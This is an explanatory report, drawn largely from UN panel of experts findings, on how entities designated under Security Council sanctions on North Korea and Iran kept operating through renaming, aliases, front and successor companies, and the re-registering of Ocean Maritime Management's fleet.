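# Renaming and front companies as a way around UN Security Council entity designations

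## What does a Security Council designation do, and what part does the name play?

The United Nations Security Council can order every UN member state to freeze a company's property. To do this, the Council or one of its committees puts the company's name on a public sanctions list, which is called designation or listing. Governments, banks, ports and suppliers everywhere must then refuse to deal with the company. Since 2006 the Council and its committees have listed about 150 companies and other organisations over the weapons programmes of North Korea and Iran. Some of them kept trading under a new name or through an unlisted firm. An international agreement that tried to restrict AI developers or sellers of computing power by naming them could have the same problem.

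The Security Council's power to designate entities comes from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Article 41 lets the Council order measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade and finance, and member states must carry them out. The UN has no bank or customs service, so a listing takes effect through national law. Each government tells the banks and companies under its jurisdiction which activities are now banned and punishes violations.

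### The committees and the panels

The Council adopted resolution 1718 on 14 October 2006, in response to North Korea's first nuclear test, and resolution 1737 on 23 December of the same year, after Iran had refused to suspend uranium enrichment. Each resolution restricted trade in sensitive goods, ordered an asset freeze (a ban on dealing with a listed party's property or making money or resources available to it) and set up a committee to look after the list. The committees go by the resolutions' numbers: the 1718 Committee for North Korea, the 1737 Committee for Iran. (The Iran sanctions ended in 2016 under the nuclear deal and came back in September 2025, old list included.)

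Each committee consists of all 15 members of the Council and decides by consensus, so one member can stop a listing. Committees make most of these decisions in writing. Under the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Security Council Committee Established Pursuant to UNSC Resolution 1737* (2007), the chair may circulate a proposal, and the committee adopts it if no member objects within five working days. The chair can shorten this to two in urgent cases. The 1718 Committee has a similar procedure. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, says in its *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet* (2018) that a member that wants more time can put a proposal on hold, normally for up to six months, with up to three more in "extraordinary circumstances".

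The Council can also bypass the committee and name companies in a resolution. That takes nine of 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which is easier to get than the consensus the committee requires. *Resolution 1929 (2010)*, which had a long annex of Iranian companies, passed by twelve votes to two with one abstention. In the committee, either opponent could have blocked every name in that annex. A year earlier, after North Korea's second nuclear test, the Council had used its power to act directly to put pressure on the 1718 Committee. In *Resolution 1874 (2009)*, it told the committee to adjust the measures, including by making new designations, and to report within thirty days. If the committee failed to act, the Council would make the adjustments itself within seven days of the report.

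The Security Council and its North Korea sanctions committee have both designated many entities. In 2024 the North Korea list held 80 individuals and 75 entities, according to the committee's page on the Council's website. Judging by the dates of the listing rounds, the Council named 42 of those entities in resolutions and the committee added the other 33.

Neither committee has investigators of its own, so the Council created panels of experts: up to seven people for North Korea under resolution 1874 (later eight), and up to eight for Iran under resolution 1929. Resolution 1874 told the North Korea panel to "gather, examine and analyze information" on how states were carrying out the sanctions, particularly on violations, and to recommend improvements. A panel can recommend that the committee list a company but cannot list one itself. It works under the committee's direction, and the Secretary-General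 picks its members after consulting the committee. The United Nations' *Letter dated 5 November 2010 from the Secretary-General* (2010) records his appointments to the Iran panel. The 2018 North Korea panel included specialists in finance, customs, maritime transport and other fields, and a national of each of the Council's five permanent members. Most of what the public knows about renamed North Korean companies comes from this panel's reports, which stopped when the Council did not renew the panel's mandate beyond 30 April 2024.

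### What an entry contains

An entry is the record of one listed person or entity. On 13 November 2026, the 1718 Committee amended its entry for a North Korean group that builds statues and monuments abroad. Mr. Sanctions (2026), a blog on sanctions compliance, reproduced the full text in *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List*.

| Field | Content | Purpose |
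|---|---|---|
| Reference number | KPe.050 | KP for North Korea, "e" for entity, then a serial number |
| Name | Mansudae Overseas Project Group of Companies | The main name, and the first thing anyone searches for |
| A.k.a. ("also known as") | Mansudae Art Studio | Other names in use |
| F.k.a. ("formerly known as") | na | Names the entity has given up; "na" means the field is empty |
| Address | Yanggakdo International Hotel, RYUS, Pyongyang | Helps to tell apart two firms with the same name |
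| Listed on | 5 August 2017, amended 26 July 2022 and 13 November 2026 | Date of the designation and of each change |
| Other information | Exported North Korean workers for construction abroad, to earn money for the government or the ruling party; reported business in 14 countries | The reasons for the listing, and anything that fits nowhere else |

The amendment itself was tiny. The committee struck Algeria from the list of countries where the group reportedly does business and left everything else alone. (The remaining 14 are supposed to be "in Africa and Southeast Asia", and one of them is Syria.)

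The entry gives no company registration number, owner, director or subsidiary that would help identify the group, and the address is a hotel. Under the 1737 Committee's guidelines, a state proposing a listing should give more detail, including the nature of the business and its leadership, but only "to the extent possible". The Iranian entries often contain even less. Of the first 77 entity entries in the UN Security Council's *The List established and maintained pursuant to Security Council res. 1737 (2006)*, 51 have no address, and only one has anything in the field for former names. For many of these companies, an outsider has only the name and a sentence of reasons to identify them by.

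The fields are not always used as their labels suggest, either. Entry IRe.077 lists the airline Yas Air. The free text at the end identifies Yas Air as the new name of Pars Air, but the f.k.a. field reads "na". A computer search of only the name fields therefore misses the old name, although a person who reads the entry to the end will see it.

### Who the freeze binds

Paragraph 8(d) of resolution 1718, on North Korea, requires states to freeze funds and economic resources "owned or controlled, directly or indirectly" by a designated party, or by "persons or entities acting on their behalf or at their direction". States must also make sure that nobody in their territory provides such parties with new funds or resources. Paragraph 12 of resolution 1737 has much the same wording for Iran and adds "entities owned or controlled by them". The Council's summary of the North Korean measures also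 includes owned and controlled companies. National rules differ on how large a share counts as ownership.

In the North Korea sanctions, "economic resources" extends well beyond bank accounts to anything that someone could use to obtain funds, goods or services, including ships. Later resolutions added duties beyond the asset freeze, and the British notice for Mansudae, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *OFSI updates its Democratic People’s Republic of Korea sanctions listings* (2026), illustrates their range. Besides freezing the group's assets, the United Kingdom bans chartering ships to it, supplying it with crews, entering into business arrangements with it and letting its ships into port, and requires its representative offices to close.

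The freeze applies to the entity, to anyone acting for it and to whatever it owns or controls, regardless of the company's name. In law, the name in an entry only identifies the entity whose assets the Council wants frozen. If Mansudae became "Pyongyang Monument Services" tomorrow, every duty would continue without interruption, and the committee would not need to meet. The same duties apply to a subsidiary that no list has mentioned.

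### How banks and suppliers use the list

A bank clerk in Maputo or a pump manufacturer in Germany can look up a name, but not who acts on whose behalf. When a sanctions list changes, the UN Secretariat e-mails governments and any private firms or individuals who have subscribed, and posts the updated list in XML, which computers can read directly. Banks or their software suppliers load the file and compare it with the names of customers and of the parties to each payment. Ports and exporters can do the same with ships, buyers and consignees, though a small exporter may just type a name into a search page.

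Governments learn of changes to an entry fairly quickly. The committee amended the Mansudae entry on a Friday, the Secretariat e-mailed notice of the change the following Monday, and the United Kingdom updated its own list on Tuesday. In Canada, such an amendment takes legal effect immediately, according to a government notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Canada implements the UN’s DPRK sanctions update* (2026).

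Name screening copes reasonably well with variant spellings. Iranian and Korean names can be written many ways in the Latin alphabet, but software can allow for near matches, and the lists include some variants. The entry for the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani has eight alternative spellings, plus three nicknames graded "low quality". Near matching only works if the new name resembles the listed one. "Mansudae Oversea Projects" would set off an alert, but "Pyongyang Monument Services" would not, because it shares only a city with the Mansudae entry. Catching it by city would mean stopping every payment that mentions Pyongyang, which is a much broader rule.

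The legal duty still applies to a listed company after it changes its name, but routine checks only compare names with the text of the list. If the new name isn't listed, a bank that pays the company may well be handling frozen property without any means of noticing. Countries differ on how much a bank ought to notice from details such as an address, a signature or a shared telephone number. Large banks do investigate beyond the name, but usually only when something prompts them to, most often a name match.

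### Five ways for the name to fail

Reports on sanctions evasion use several terms loosely, and sometimes interchangeably, for different situations. An asset freeze is not equally effective in all of them. The example used here is an invented company, Orrin Valve, which the Council has listed for supplying a missile programme.

Suppose Orrin changes its name to Lowmark Controls in its national company registry but keeps the same staff, factory and debts. This is **renaming**, and Yas Air is a real example. Lowmark is the same company as Orrin, so the freeze still applies in full. The committee can update the list by adding the new name to the existing entry, but until it does, a search for "Lowmark Controls" will find no match.

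An **alias** is an additional name that a company uses alongside its own. Orrin keeps its registered name at home and signs its foreign contracts as "OVC Export". There is still only one company, so the legal position is the same as with renaming. The a.k.a. field exists for this case, but the Council has not always used it. The Iran list describes three names, Sabalan, SAPICO and Tiz Pars, as cover names for the Shahid Hemmat Industrial Group, a missile manufacturer. Each of the three has its own entry and number, and the a.k.a. field in the manufacturer's entry is empty.

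A **front company** is a separate firm that acts for the designated one. Pell Trading is a wholesaler with an office, employees and ordinary customers, but it also orders machine parts in its own name, with Orrin's money, and passes them on to Orrin. Because Pell acts on Orrin's behalf, the freeze covers it from the first such order, whether or not Pell itself is listed. The seller of the parts sees a wholesaler with a trading history, and the evidence of Pell's link to Orrin is in Pell's own books. Four Iranian firms, Electro Sanam, Ettehad Technical Group, Joza Industrial and Safety Equipment Procurement, are listed explicitly as front companies for Iran's Aerospace Industries Organization.

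A **shell company** has little or no staff or business. Sedge Nine Ltd consists of a registration certificate, a postal address and a bank account. Orrin owns it, so the freeze covers whatever is in the account. People often confuse shells with fronts, which are companies that act for somebody in the background. A company can be both, but Pell is only a front because it has a warehouse and employees. Many shells hide nobody and are legal.

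The hardest case is the **successor**, a separate company that takes over the listed company's work. Orrin's engineers move to Hask Engineering, its customers follow, and Orrin becomes inactive. Hask may have existed for years before the listing. If Orrin's managers still give the orders at Hask, or Orrin holds the shares, then the words about control and direction apply and Hask is frozen too. If Hask has other owners and takes no instructions from anyone at Orrin, those words do not clearly apply, even though the same people are making the same valves for the same missiles. The 1718 Committee can list Hask separately, since its criteria cover anyone who has contributed to the banned programmes or to the evasion of sanctions. But that is a new designation, and any of the 15 members can object to it.

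## How did listed North Korean companies go on trading?

Most listed North Korean companies kept their own names and added others. Some used aliases and front companies abroad, and the country's main arms dealer lost much of its trade to a company that had already existed for years. Outside the shipping fleet, which renamed its vessels, hardly any listed company seems to have dropped its old name altogether. These are the main cases:

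| Listed party | Listed | What happened | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| KOMID, arms dealer | April 2009 | Green Pine took over many of its activities | Successor |
| Tanchon Commercial Bank | April 2009 | Tanchon officials ran another bank, Amroggang | Separate bank under the same managers |
| Ryonha, machine-tool maker | January 2013 | Sold its machines as Millim, KORTEC and Korea Machinery Trade | Aliases, partly used by local agents |
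| Reconnaissance General Bureau, military intelligence | March 2016 | Reportedly ran Pan Systems Pyongyang, which sold radios as Glocom | Front company |
| Mansudae, monument builder | August 2017 | Before its own listing, built a munitions factory with KOMID | Possibly a front for KOMID |

Almost all the evidence comes from the UN panel of experts on North Korea. Its members had no subpoena power and no access to the country, according to the panel's *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011). They worked from public records and from what governments and others told them in confidence. The evidence for a link between two companies may therefore be a signed contract, a shared telephone number, or only a statement from a government that the panel does not name.

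### KOMID and Tanchon

In April 2009 the 1718 Committee listed the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation (KOMID), North Korea's main arms dealer and exporter of missile equipment, and Tanchon Commercial Bank, which handled the money for KOMID's sales. On 2 May 2012 it added Green Pine Associated Corporation, Amroggang Development Banking Corporation and Korea Heungjin Trading Company. By then Green Pine had taken over many of KOMID's activities and accounted for about half of North Korea's arms exports, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Committee Determines Entities, Goods Subject to Measures Imposed* (2012). Tanchon officials managed Amroggang. KOMID used Heungjin for trading, and Heungjin had also been used to buy a digital controller suitable for missile design.

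North Korea could move a listed company's business to one that already existed. Amroggang dates from 2006. The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2015) reports that Green Pine's Beijing office had been in the Chinese business registry since February 2003, six years before KOMID's listing and more than three years before the first UN sanctions on North Korea. It seems unlikely that anyone set up Green Pine as a backup. A government that already owns two arms dealers can send one's orders to the other, and a bank looking for suspicious new companies in the spring of 2009 would have had no reason to flag Green Pine.

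Investigators had trouble telling whether a name was an alias of a listed company or belonged to a separate one. In 2011 the UN Panel of Experts published a dozen names for KOMID that it had received from several governments and that were missing from the UN list. It included Green Pine and Heungjin as aliases, but warned that some of the names might belong to affiliates or intermediaries. A year later the committee listed Green Pine and Heungjin as separate companies. The distinction hardly matters to a bank, because the name is on the list either way, but a separate listing needs its own grounds.

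There is little public evidence that KOMID controlled Green Pine. The committee's announcement mentions no shareholder, manager or instruction that connects them. Green Pine's address was care of the headquarters of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's military intelligence agency, so it probably took its orders from there. Both companies ultimately belong to the North Korean state, but so does almost every company in the country, so state ownership does not establish that KOMID controlled Green Pine. For Amroggang, the committee did say who ran the bank, although it published no individuals' names or documents.

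The case of Heungjin is less clear. The committee wrote that it suspected the company of supplying Iran. The panel later found that the director of Heungjin's office in Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border, had the same name as the director of an office in Dalian. The Dalian office's Chinese name differed only slightly from KOMID's. A first secretary at North Korea's embassy in Beijing also shared the directors' name, written in the same Chinese characters. China replied that it had revoked Heungjin's licence in 2006 and the Dandong office's in April 2015.

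KOMID could still sell missiles four years after its listing, although Green Pine had taken over a large part of its trade. On 29 August 2013, a Sudanese company signed two contracts, worth about €5.1 million, to buy 100 rocket control sections and 80 air-to-ground missiles from Chosun Keuncheon Technology Trade Company, reportedly a front for KOMID. KOMID's reported president, Kang Myong Chol, signed for the seller, and travel information shows that he had arrived in Sudan the day before. A government gave this material to the UN Panel of Experts (2017), and Sudan did not answer the panel's questions. If the documents are genuine, they are much better evidence of control than anything in the Green Pine case, because the listed company's own chief signed the front's contracts.

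### Green Pine after its own listing

Green Pine's May 2012 entry on the UN list included eight aliases, some of them variant spellings. Three months later, it used one of those aliases, Natural Resources Development and Investment Corporation, to form a mining joint venture with a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. A search of the UN list would have identified the North Korean partner from the start. In March 2013, an Australian company announced on the Australian Securities Exchange that it intended to acquire a sublicence from the venture. The exchange took action, and the company cancelled the deal in September 2014, before any mining had begun.

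A company called *National* Resources Development and Investment Corporation tried to set up a similar venture. According to the 2017 UN Panel of Experts, a government confirmed that this was also Green Pine. The Beijing office of the "Natural" company was still active in the business registry, with a licence valid until May 2031. It had registered in Chinese characters, while the committee had published the alias in English and romanised Korean. China investigated and told the panel that the office's relationship to Green Pine was unknown.

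The panel also tracked three people, including Kim Song Il, a director of Greenpine International in Hong Kong. The panel had published that company's name as a Green Pine alias in 2011, but it was not among the eight aliases in the committee's entry. Kim also ran two trading companies in Beijing. American authorities arrested him for trying to buy military equipment, including night-vision goggles, and the signature on his plea agreement matched the one on his Hong Kong company papers. Customs records show that one of his Beijing companies had exported boat engines and radar to Angola, where Green Pine had supplied naval patrol boats. The panel concluded that Kim worked at Green Pine's direction. China replied that the two Beijing companies had moved from their registered address.

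Choe Kwang Hyok, a former legal representative of Green Pine's Beijing office, became chief executive of Beijing King Helong. The Chinese characters for King Helong, read in Korean, give "Ku'mhaeryong", and Ku'mhaeryong Company is one of Green Pine's eight listed aliases. Choe also ran the Beijing office of another North Korean firm, Korea Unhasu, on the same floor as Green Pine's. No document shows Green Pine giving King Helong an order, but a former Green Pine representative is unlikely to have picked that name by chance.

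The third, Pak Won Il, had also represented Green Pine in Beijing. He then appeared as chief representative of Korea Unsong Trading Corporation, which registered in January 2014 at an address next to the North Korean embassy. Little else connects Unsong with Green Pine, and Pak may simply have changed employers. China said it knew of no relationship between Green Pine and either King Helong or Unsong.

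### Ryonha's machines

Korea Ryonha Machinery Joint Venture Corporation makes computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal parts precisely enough for use in missile and nuclear programmes. The Security Council listed it in January 2013, but this changed little at home. Ryonha exhibited at both Pyongyang International Trade Fairs that year, with its machines in the centre of the hall at the spring fair, and again in spring 2014.

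Information on Ryonha's earlier payments shows that it was trading abroad as Millim Technology Company before the Council listed it, through a foreign intermediary who hid its part in the payments. Millim opened an office in Beijing in September 2010 and another in Dandong in May 2012. The UN Panel of Experts wrote in 2015 that both seemed to be shells, registered at addresses that other North Korean firms also used. The committee accepted Millim as an alias of Ryonha in August 2013, but the Chinese name on the two offices' registrations was still missing from the list when the panel reported.

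In October 2013 Ryonha's representative in China, Sung Pyong Jin, took part in a trade fair in Dandong under another alias. The press widely reported that Ryonha had been there. Li Yi then adopted two new names for the business, Korea Machinery Trade Co. and KORTEC. Li worked for Dandong Yisheng Trade Co., a sales agent in the same part of the city as Ryonha's office, and the machines he offered under the KORTEC name were identical to Ryonha's. The sequence suggests that publicity did more than the listing to make the sellers change names, since in the nine months after the listing they had adopted only a new alias for the fair.

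KORTEC had previously been the name of a company in Russia that Ryonha, calling itself Koryo Technological Corporation, had supplied with metalworking equipment. On 19 July 2013, six months after the listing, KORTEC's website still offered at least three machines identical to Ryonha's. Russia told the panel that such online sources were unreliable and that KORTEC had ended its relationship with Ryonha after the listing. In December 2014 the panel found that the website's telephone number belonged to a company selling doors, and Russia confirmed this. That fits Russia's account fairly well, because websites often stay online after the businesses behind them close. The panel thought that the brand had moved from Russia to China.

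KORTEC's identity is unclear. The panel treated it in some places as a Russian customer and in others as an alias of Ryonha, and recommended that the committee add it to Ryonha's entry as an alias. Yet the panel could not find out who worked for KORTEC. A Taiwanese manufacturer remembered a KORTEC employee approaching it at an exhibition in 2012 or 2013, but said no business resulted. Selling another company's machines under its own brand does not make a dealer the same company as the manufacturer, though the freeze can still cover the dealer as the manufacturer's agent.

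A second Chinese agent, Suzhou Hanwei, was more open about its connections. The machinery company, based near Shanghai, described itself on its website as the main agent of Korea Millim Technology Corporation, which it called North Korea's largest military enterprise. The site had carried Ryonha's advertisement since at least October 2012, before Ryonha was listed. The company told the panel that the cooperation had not involved any transaction of goods. The panel found two of Suzhou Hanwei's milling machines very similar to Ryonha models and was still investigating the relationship when it reported.

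The machines are the best evidence in the Ryonha case. The sellers could easily change the name on a brochure, but the panel could still compare the photographs and model numbers. It attached a catalogue of known Ryonha products to its report and asked governments to watch for any sale of them.

### Glocom and Pan Systems

In July 2016 a government intercepted an air shipment from China to Eritrea. The 45 boxes contained military radios, encrypted microphones, antennas and camouflaged rucksacks. Some of the goods were labelled "Glocom". Inspectors from the panel found cigarette packaging printed in Korean and labels reading "made in DPR Korea" used as stiffening inside the rucksacks.

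Glocom, short for Global Communications Co., advertised itself as a Malaysian maker of military radios with a presence in more than ten countries. It claimed to have exhibited at three regional arms fairs since 2006. But Glocom was not a registered company, and nobody was at its stated address. Two registered Malaysian companies acted for it. International Golden Services was its contact point, and International Global Systems had registered its website. The 2017 UN Panel of Experts traced Glocom to Pan Systems Pyongyang, a North Korean company. An invoice to one of Glocom's suppliers had the Pyongyang company's address on it, and Glocom's stamp contained the letters "NKPY-PAN". Someone had blurred or blacked out the Korean characters in Glocom's catalogue.

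The business was profitable. Glocom sold one of its radios for about $8,000, including accessories, and the five electronic cards inside were worth around $15 in total. Pan Systems Pyongyang paid its suppliers from accounts at a North Korean bank, held in its own name and that of International Global Systems. It had been moving money abroad this way since 1998.

Glocom was a front for Pan Systems Pyongyang, which the Council had not listed. South Korea had listed Pan Systems under its own law on 8 March 2016, and the panel recommended that the committee do the same. Until then, the UN asset freeze could apply to Pan Systems only if it was working for someone on the list. According to the panel, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, which the Council had listed in March 2016, operated Pan Systems. The panel also found that KOMID regularly sent the company money.

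The documents connecting Glocom to Pan Systems are about as strong as this kind of evidence gets. Pan Systems' connection to the intelligence agency is harder to assess, because the panel attributed it only to "information obtained by the Panel" and did not publish that information. Without that second connection, a supplier who sold parts to Glocom in 2016 might still have broken the arms embargo, but it would be much harder to show that the supplier had dealt with a listed party.

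A company in Singapore also had nearly the same name, Pan Systems (S) Pte Ltd. Its director said he had begun doing business with North Korea in 1996 and had later agreed to an unofficial representative office in Pyongyang under Ryang Su Nyo. He denied that the office was a branch of his company and said he had known nothing of Ryang's activities for the past ten years. But Ryang had made at least seven trips to Singapore since 2014 and, according to the panel, met him there. The director said she had come for medical reasons. Kim Chang Hyok, who represented the network in Malaysia, had made 58 trips to Singapore since 2012. The director said he hardly ever saw Kim, but the panel had information that he had made sure Kim would attend the annual Pan Systems staff dinner.

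Malaysia had not replied by the time the panel reported. Glocom's website went offline shortly after the panel wrote to the two Malaysian companies.

### Mansudae in Africa

Mansudae Overseas Project Group of Companies has built statues and public buildings in at least 15 African countries. In Namibia it also worked at military bases and, from 2010, built a munitions factory at Oamites. KOMID, which had been listed a year earlier, supplied key components for the factory. In October 2012, boxes stencilled with a KOMID contract number were in the port of Walvis Bay.

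Namibia admitted both companies had been involved and said the project had stopped in April 2015. In June 2016 it announced that it was ending both companies' services. The panel asked for confirmation but had received none by early 2017.

The UN Panel of Experts recommended listing Mansudae in 2017, partly because it had worked on KOMID's behalf at the factory. There is solid evidence that the two worked together, including shipping papers and the customer's own admission, but it is an inference that Mansudae took instructions from KOMID. A builder and an equipment supplier often work on one site for the same customer without either directing the other. Mansudae also had plenty of its own business. Angola counted more than 56 of its construction projects up to February 2015, and panel members who visited in September 2016 saw its staff operating heavy machinery at a mausoleum complex it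 had built there.

The Council listed Mansudae in August 2017. Its Angolan company was easy to connect to it because Angola's business registry recorded Mansudae's Namibian company as the owner of 90 per cent of the shares. The links to other reported substitutes are much less certain. Some accounts describe Paekho, another North Korean company, as a substitute for Mansudae, but Mansudae's UN entry does not mention it. Similar work would not prove the connection, because other North Korean companies did such work too. Rungrado, a trading corporation controlled by the ruling party, sent workers to Polish construction sites and naval yards. Shared managers, money or contracts would be better evidence that Paekho is Mansudae under another name.

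Part of Mansudae's business was sending North Korean workers abroad. In 2017 the Council banned all income-earning work by North Koreans in other countries and ordered governments to send the workers home by 2019. The ban covers every company, listed or not, so changing a company's name does not get around it, but the trade continues. Eleven governments now monitor the sanctions in place of the panel, as the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. In *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are still working in at least 17 countries, and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. According to the team, Russia brings some of them in on student visas, which conceals their work without any change to the employer's name.

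### The people stayed

In 2015 the UN Panel of Experts concluded that North Korea's networks abroad looked complicated but depended on a small number of people. The networks could quickly replace a shell company, but the people who had set it up and managed it remained, "often for years". In 2017 the panel found much the same, and added that trusted individuals were running several companies at once, each for a different kind of business.

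The shipments to Eritrea are a good example. The company named as shipper of the Glocom radios in 2016 was Beijing Chengxing Trading. Its majority owner, Pei Minhao, had been its legal representative until that February. Commercial databases also listed Pei as a director of another Beijing firm, Guangcaiweixing, and that firm had been the shipper of a suspect cargo for Eritrea which a government intercepted in 2012. Pei was a director of a third company as well, Beijing New Technology, which a government identified as a front for KOMID. Anyone who had looked up the shipper's name in 2016 would have found an electronics and machinery trader with no record of violations. Looking up its owner would have led to the earlier shipment. (China searched its cargo and customs data for June and July 2016 and told the panel that it could find no matching shipment from the mainland.)

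Kang Mun Kil, who bought equipment for North Korea's nuclear programme, was connected with at least three company names before the Council listed him in March 2016. He represented Namchongang Trading Corporation, which the committee listed in July 2009, and Namhung Trading Corporation, whose Beijing office dated from 2005. In August 2013 Chinese newspapers named him as the legal representative of Taeryonggang, a Dalian company with the same telephone and fax numbers as Namchongang. The resolution that listed Kang also recorded Namhung as an alias of Namchongang.

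This finding calls for some caution because the panel discovered many of its links by searching company registers for people it already knew about. That method is good at finding networks that kept their people, but it would miss any that replaced them. The registers also don't always show who is in charge. The 2017 report describes listed companies changing their directors along with their names and addresses. Korean names can be ambiguous too, so the panel often had to rely on a match in Chinese characters, which is fairly convincing for a rare name but much less so for a common one.

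Some representatives of listed entities did not need a front company. In March 2016 the Council listed two representatives of Tanchon Commercial Bank in Vietnam, seven years after the committee had listed the bank. Vietnam replied that it had never authorised Tanchon to open a branch or subsidiary and could find no information about the bank. Both men had been on the staff of the North Korean embassy in Hanoi, one as third secretary.

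## How did Ocean Maritime Management keep its ships at sea after it was listed?

Ocean Maritime Management Company (OMM), North Korea's main shipping company, kept its ships at sea by renaming them and transferring them on paper to other owners and managers. Within five months of its listing, it had done this with almost the whole fleet, and most of the ships were still visiting foreign ports. Investigators could follow them because each ship has an identification number that stays the same when its name changes. In 2016 the Security Council listed the ships themselves, and ports began to turn them away. Some North Korean ships then started to hide or falsify their numbers.

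### Thirteen new names

The 1718 Committee listed OMM on 28 July 2014 for its key role in arranging an arms shipment. A year earlier, Panama had stopped the OMM ship carrying the weapons, the *Chong Chon Gang*, on its way home from Cuba. The weapons, which included two MiG-21 fighter jets, were under thousands of tons of sugar, according to The Maritime Executive's *Detained North Korean Ship to be Scrapped* (2016). OMM belonged to North Korea's Ministry of Land and Marine Transport and handled the charters, crews, insurance and repairs of its ships.

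OMM controlled 14 active ships when the committee listed it. The UN Panel of Experts found that by 10 December 2014, 13 of them had new registered owners and managers. OMM no longer appeared in the database that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, keeps of who owns and runs each ship. Officials at North Korea's embassy in London, where the IMO has its headquarters, had submitted the changes. The remaining ship was stuck in Mexico.

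All 13 ships also got new names, the first two on 1 August and the last seven on 1 October. Each went to a new **single-ship company**, which owns one ship and usually shares its name. The *Hwang Gum San 2*, for example, became the *Hui Chon*, and its ownership passed from Hwanggumsan Shipping to Huichon Shipping. (Iran's national shipping line had moved its ships between companies in a similar way a few years earlier.) Two new firms, Haejin Ship Management and Yongjin Ship Management, took over managing 11 ships. A third firm managed one, and the *Chong Chon Gang*'s new owner managed that ship itself. The *Pho Thae* also got a new name, owner and manager, although it had been scrapped by 22 August.

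North Korea may have begun the paperwork before the listing. The panel's table gives Haejin's date of incorporation as 30 April 2014 and Yongjin's as 30 June, and North Korea had good reason to prepare, since Panama had found the weapons a year before the listing. But the dates may not be reliable. Haejin, Yongjin and three of the new shipowning companies have consecutive IMO company numbers, ignoring the final check digit, and one of the five dates from 30 July, two days after the listing. All five were therefore probably added to the IMO database together, after the listing, and North Korea's word may be the only evidence for the earlier dates.

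### The number on the hull

An IMO number is a seven-digit number assigned to a ship. According to the International Compliance Association's *Sanctions circumvention at sea*, it stays the same when the ship gets a new name, flag or owner. Owners have to mark it permanently on the ship. The panel used these numbers to match the ships' old names to their new ones.

The table below follows six of the ships. The 2017 names come from a list that the UN Security Council 1718 Committee (2017) sent to governments that June.

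| IMO number | Name before the listing | Name in October 2014 | Latest name by June 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7937317 | Chong Chon Gang | Tong Hung San | Tong Hung San |
| 8405270 | Hwang Gum San 2 | Hui Chon | Song Phyong 7 |
| 8829555 | Po Thong Gang | O Rang | Song Phyong 1 |
| 8018912 | Jon Jin 2 | Ryong Rim | Sin Pho 09 |
| 8133530 | Jang Ja San Chong Nyon Ho | Song Jin | Hongwon 88 |
| 8328197 | Mu Du Bong | Mu Du Bong | Scrapped in 2016 |

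Shipping companies have IMO numbers too, but these did not help in the same way. A ship keeps its number when it changes hands because it is still the same hull. Huichon Shipping was a new company on paper, so it got a new number with no connection to Hwanggumsan Shipping's. It is difficult to find an identifier for companies that works as well as a ship's number.

### Agents abroad

A ship in a foreign port needs someone to book its berth, pay its bills and deal with the authorities. OMM had used people and firms in at least ten countries for this: Brazil, China, Egypt, Greece, Japan, Malaysia, Peru, Russia, Singapore and Thailand. In most of them it had no registered company, and its representatives worked inside local shipping firms or North Korean embassies. Ju Yong Gun, for example, was heavily involved in running OMM's ships while he was first secretary at the embassy in Brasilia from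 2010 to 2012.

OMM also separated the running of its ships from the payments for them. Its office in Dalian, China, ordered spare parts for the *Chong Chon Gang* from a European company, and Chinpo Shipping in Singapore paid. Some of OMM's agents gave instructions to leave ships' names out of payments. A bank screening such a payment would therefore have had little to link it to OMM, even before the ships' names changed. Singapore later brought criminal charges against Chinpo.

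OMM's network probably no longer covered all ten countries when the committee listed the company. OMM's office in Peru seems to have been active until 2007, and its agents in Egypt, Greece and Brazil had apparently stopped working for it by the end of 2012. Its last representative in Singapore left in February 2014. The panel's best evidence of an agent at work after the listing comes from Thailand. Ri Phyong Gu, who also called himself Steven Lee, had represented OMM in Bangkok since at least 2005 and was an employee of a Thai firm, Mariner's Shipping and Trading.

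### What the ports did

Between the listing and early 2015, 12 of the 14 ships stayed in, visited or came close to foreign ports. Foreign inspectors boarded six of the fleet's ships under port state control, the routine checks that countries make on visiting ships. The panel knew of no country that had frozen any of them.

An inspector who looked up the *Hui Chon* would have found Huichon Shipping as owner and Pyongjin as manager, neither of which was on the UN list. The panel asked the committee to state explicitly that an asset freeze applied to ships, so some governments may also have been unsure whether it did. The panel recommended adding 34 company names, with their IMO numbers, to OMM's entry on the list.

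Governments shared little of the information they had. In 2013 the Council had called on them to tell the committee about North Korean ships that changed names or owners, possibly to evade sanctions. By the time the panel wrote, the committee had received no such information about OMM's fleet. 38 North's *The 2016 UN Panel of Experts Report* (2016), an analysis of the panel's next report, harshly criticized this kind of failure, calling some governments' internal procedures "wholly inadequate" a decade after the first sanctions.

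OMM also had little trouble insuring its ships. Reputable insurers avoided North Korean ships, but the Korea Shipowners' Protection & Indemnity Association, which possibly insured every ship under the North Korean flag, covered several of OMM's. It insured the *Mu Du Bong* before and after the listing.

### The one that ran aground

The *Mu Du Bong*, a 6,700-ton freighter, was the only ship that did not change its name. On 14 July 2014, two weeks before the listing, it ran onto a reef off the Mexican port of Tuxpan. Ri, in Bangkok, obtained insurance papers with false dates that made the cover include the grounding. On 5 August he signed a salvage agreement as the legal representative of Mudubong Shipping, the ship's registered owner.

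Mexico first held the *Mu Du Bong* over the damage to the reef. Before Mexico could release the ship, the UN told it of evidence that the ship belonged to OMM, according to a Mexican foreign ministry statement reported by MarineLink (2015). The IMO database had for years named Mudubong Shipping as the owner and another company, Taedonggang Sonbak, as the manager, so Mexico could not have learned of the link to OMM there.

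The panel also had records from port inspectors in other countries, who had recorded OMM as the ship's owner or operator from 2010 to August 2014. A contract of 21 May 2014 between OMM and Mudubong Shipping named OMM as manager and operator, and the ship had given OMM's account in its dealings with a foreign agent. After the listing, the captain kept taking instructions from an e-mail address that Ri used. This evidence is strong, and much of it exists only because OMM openly used its own name until it was listed.

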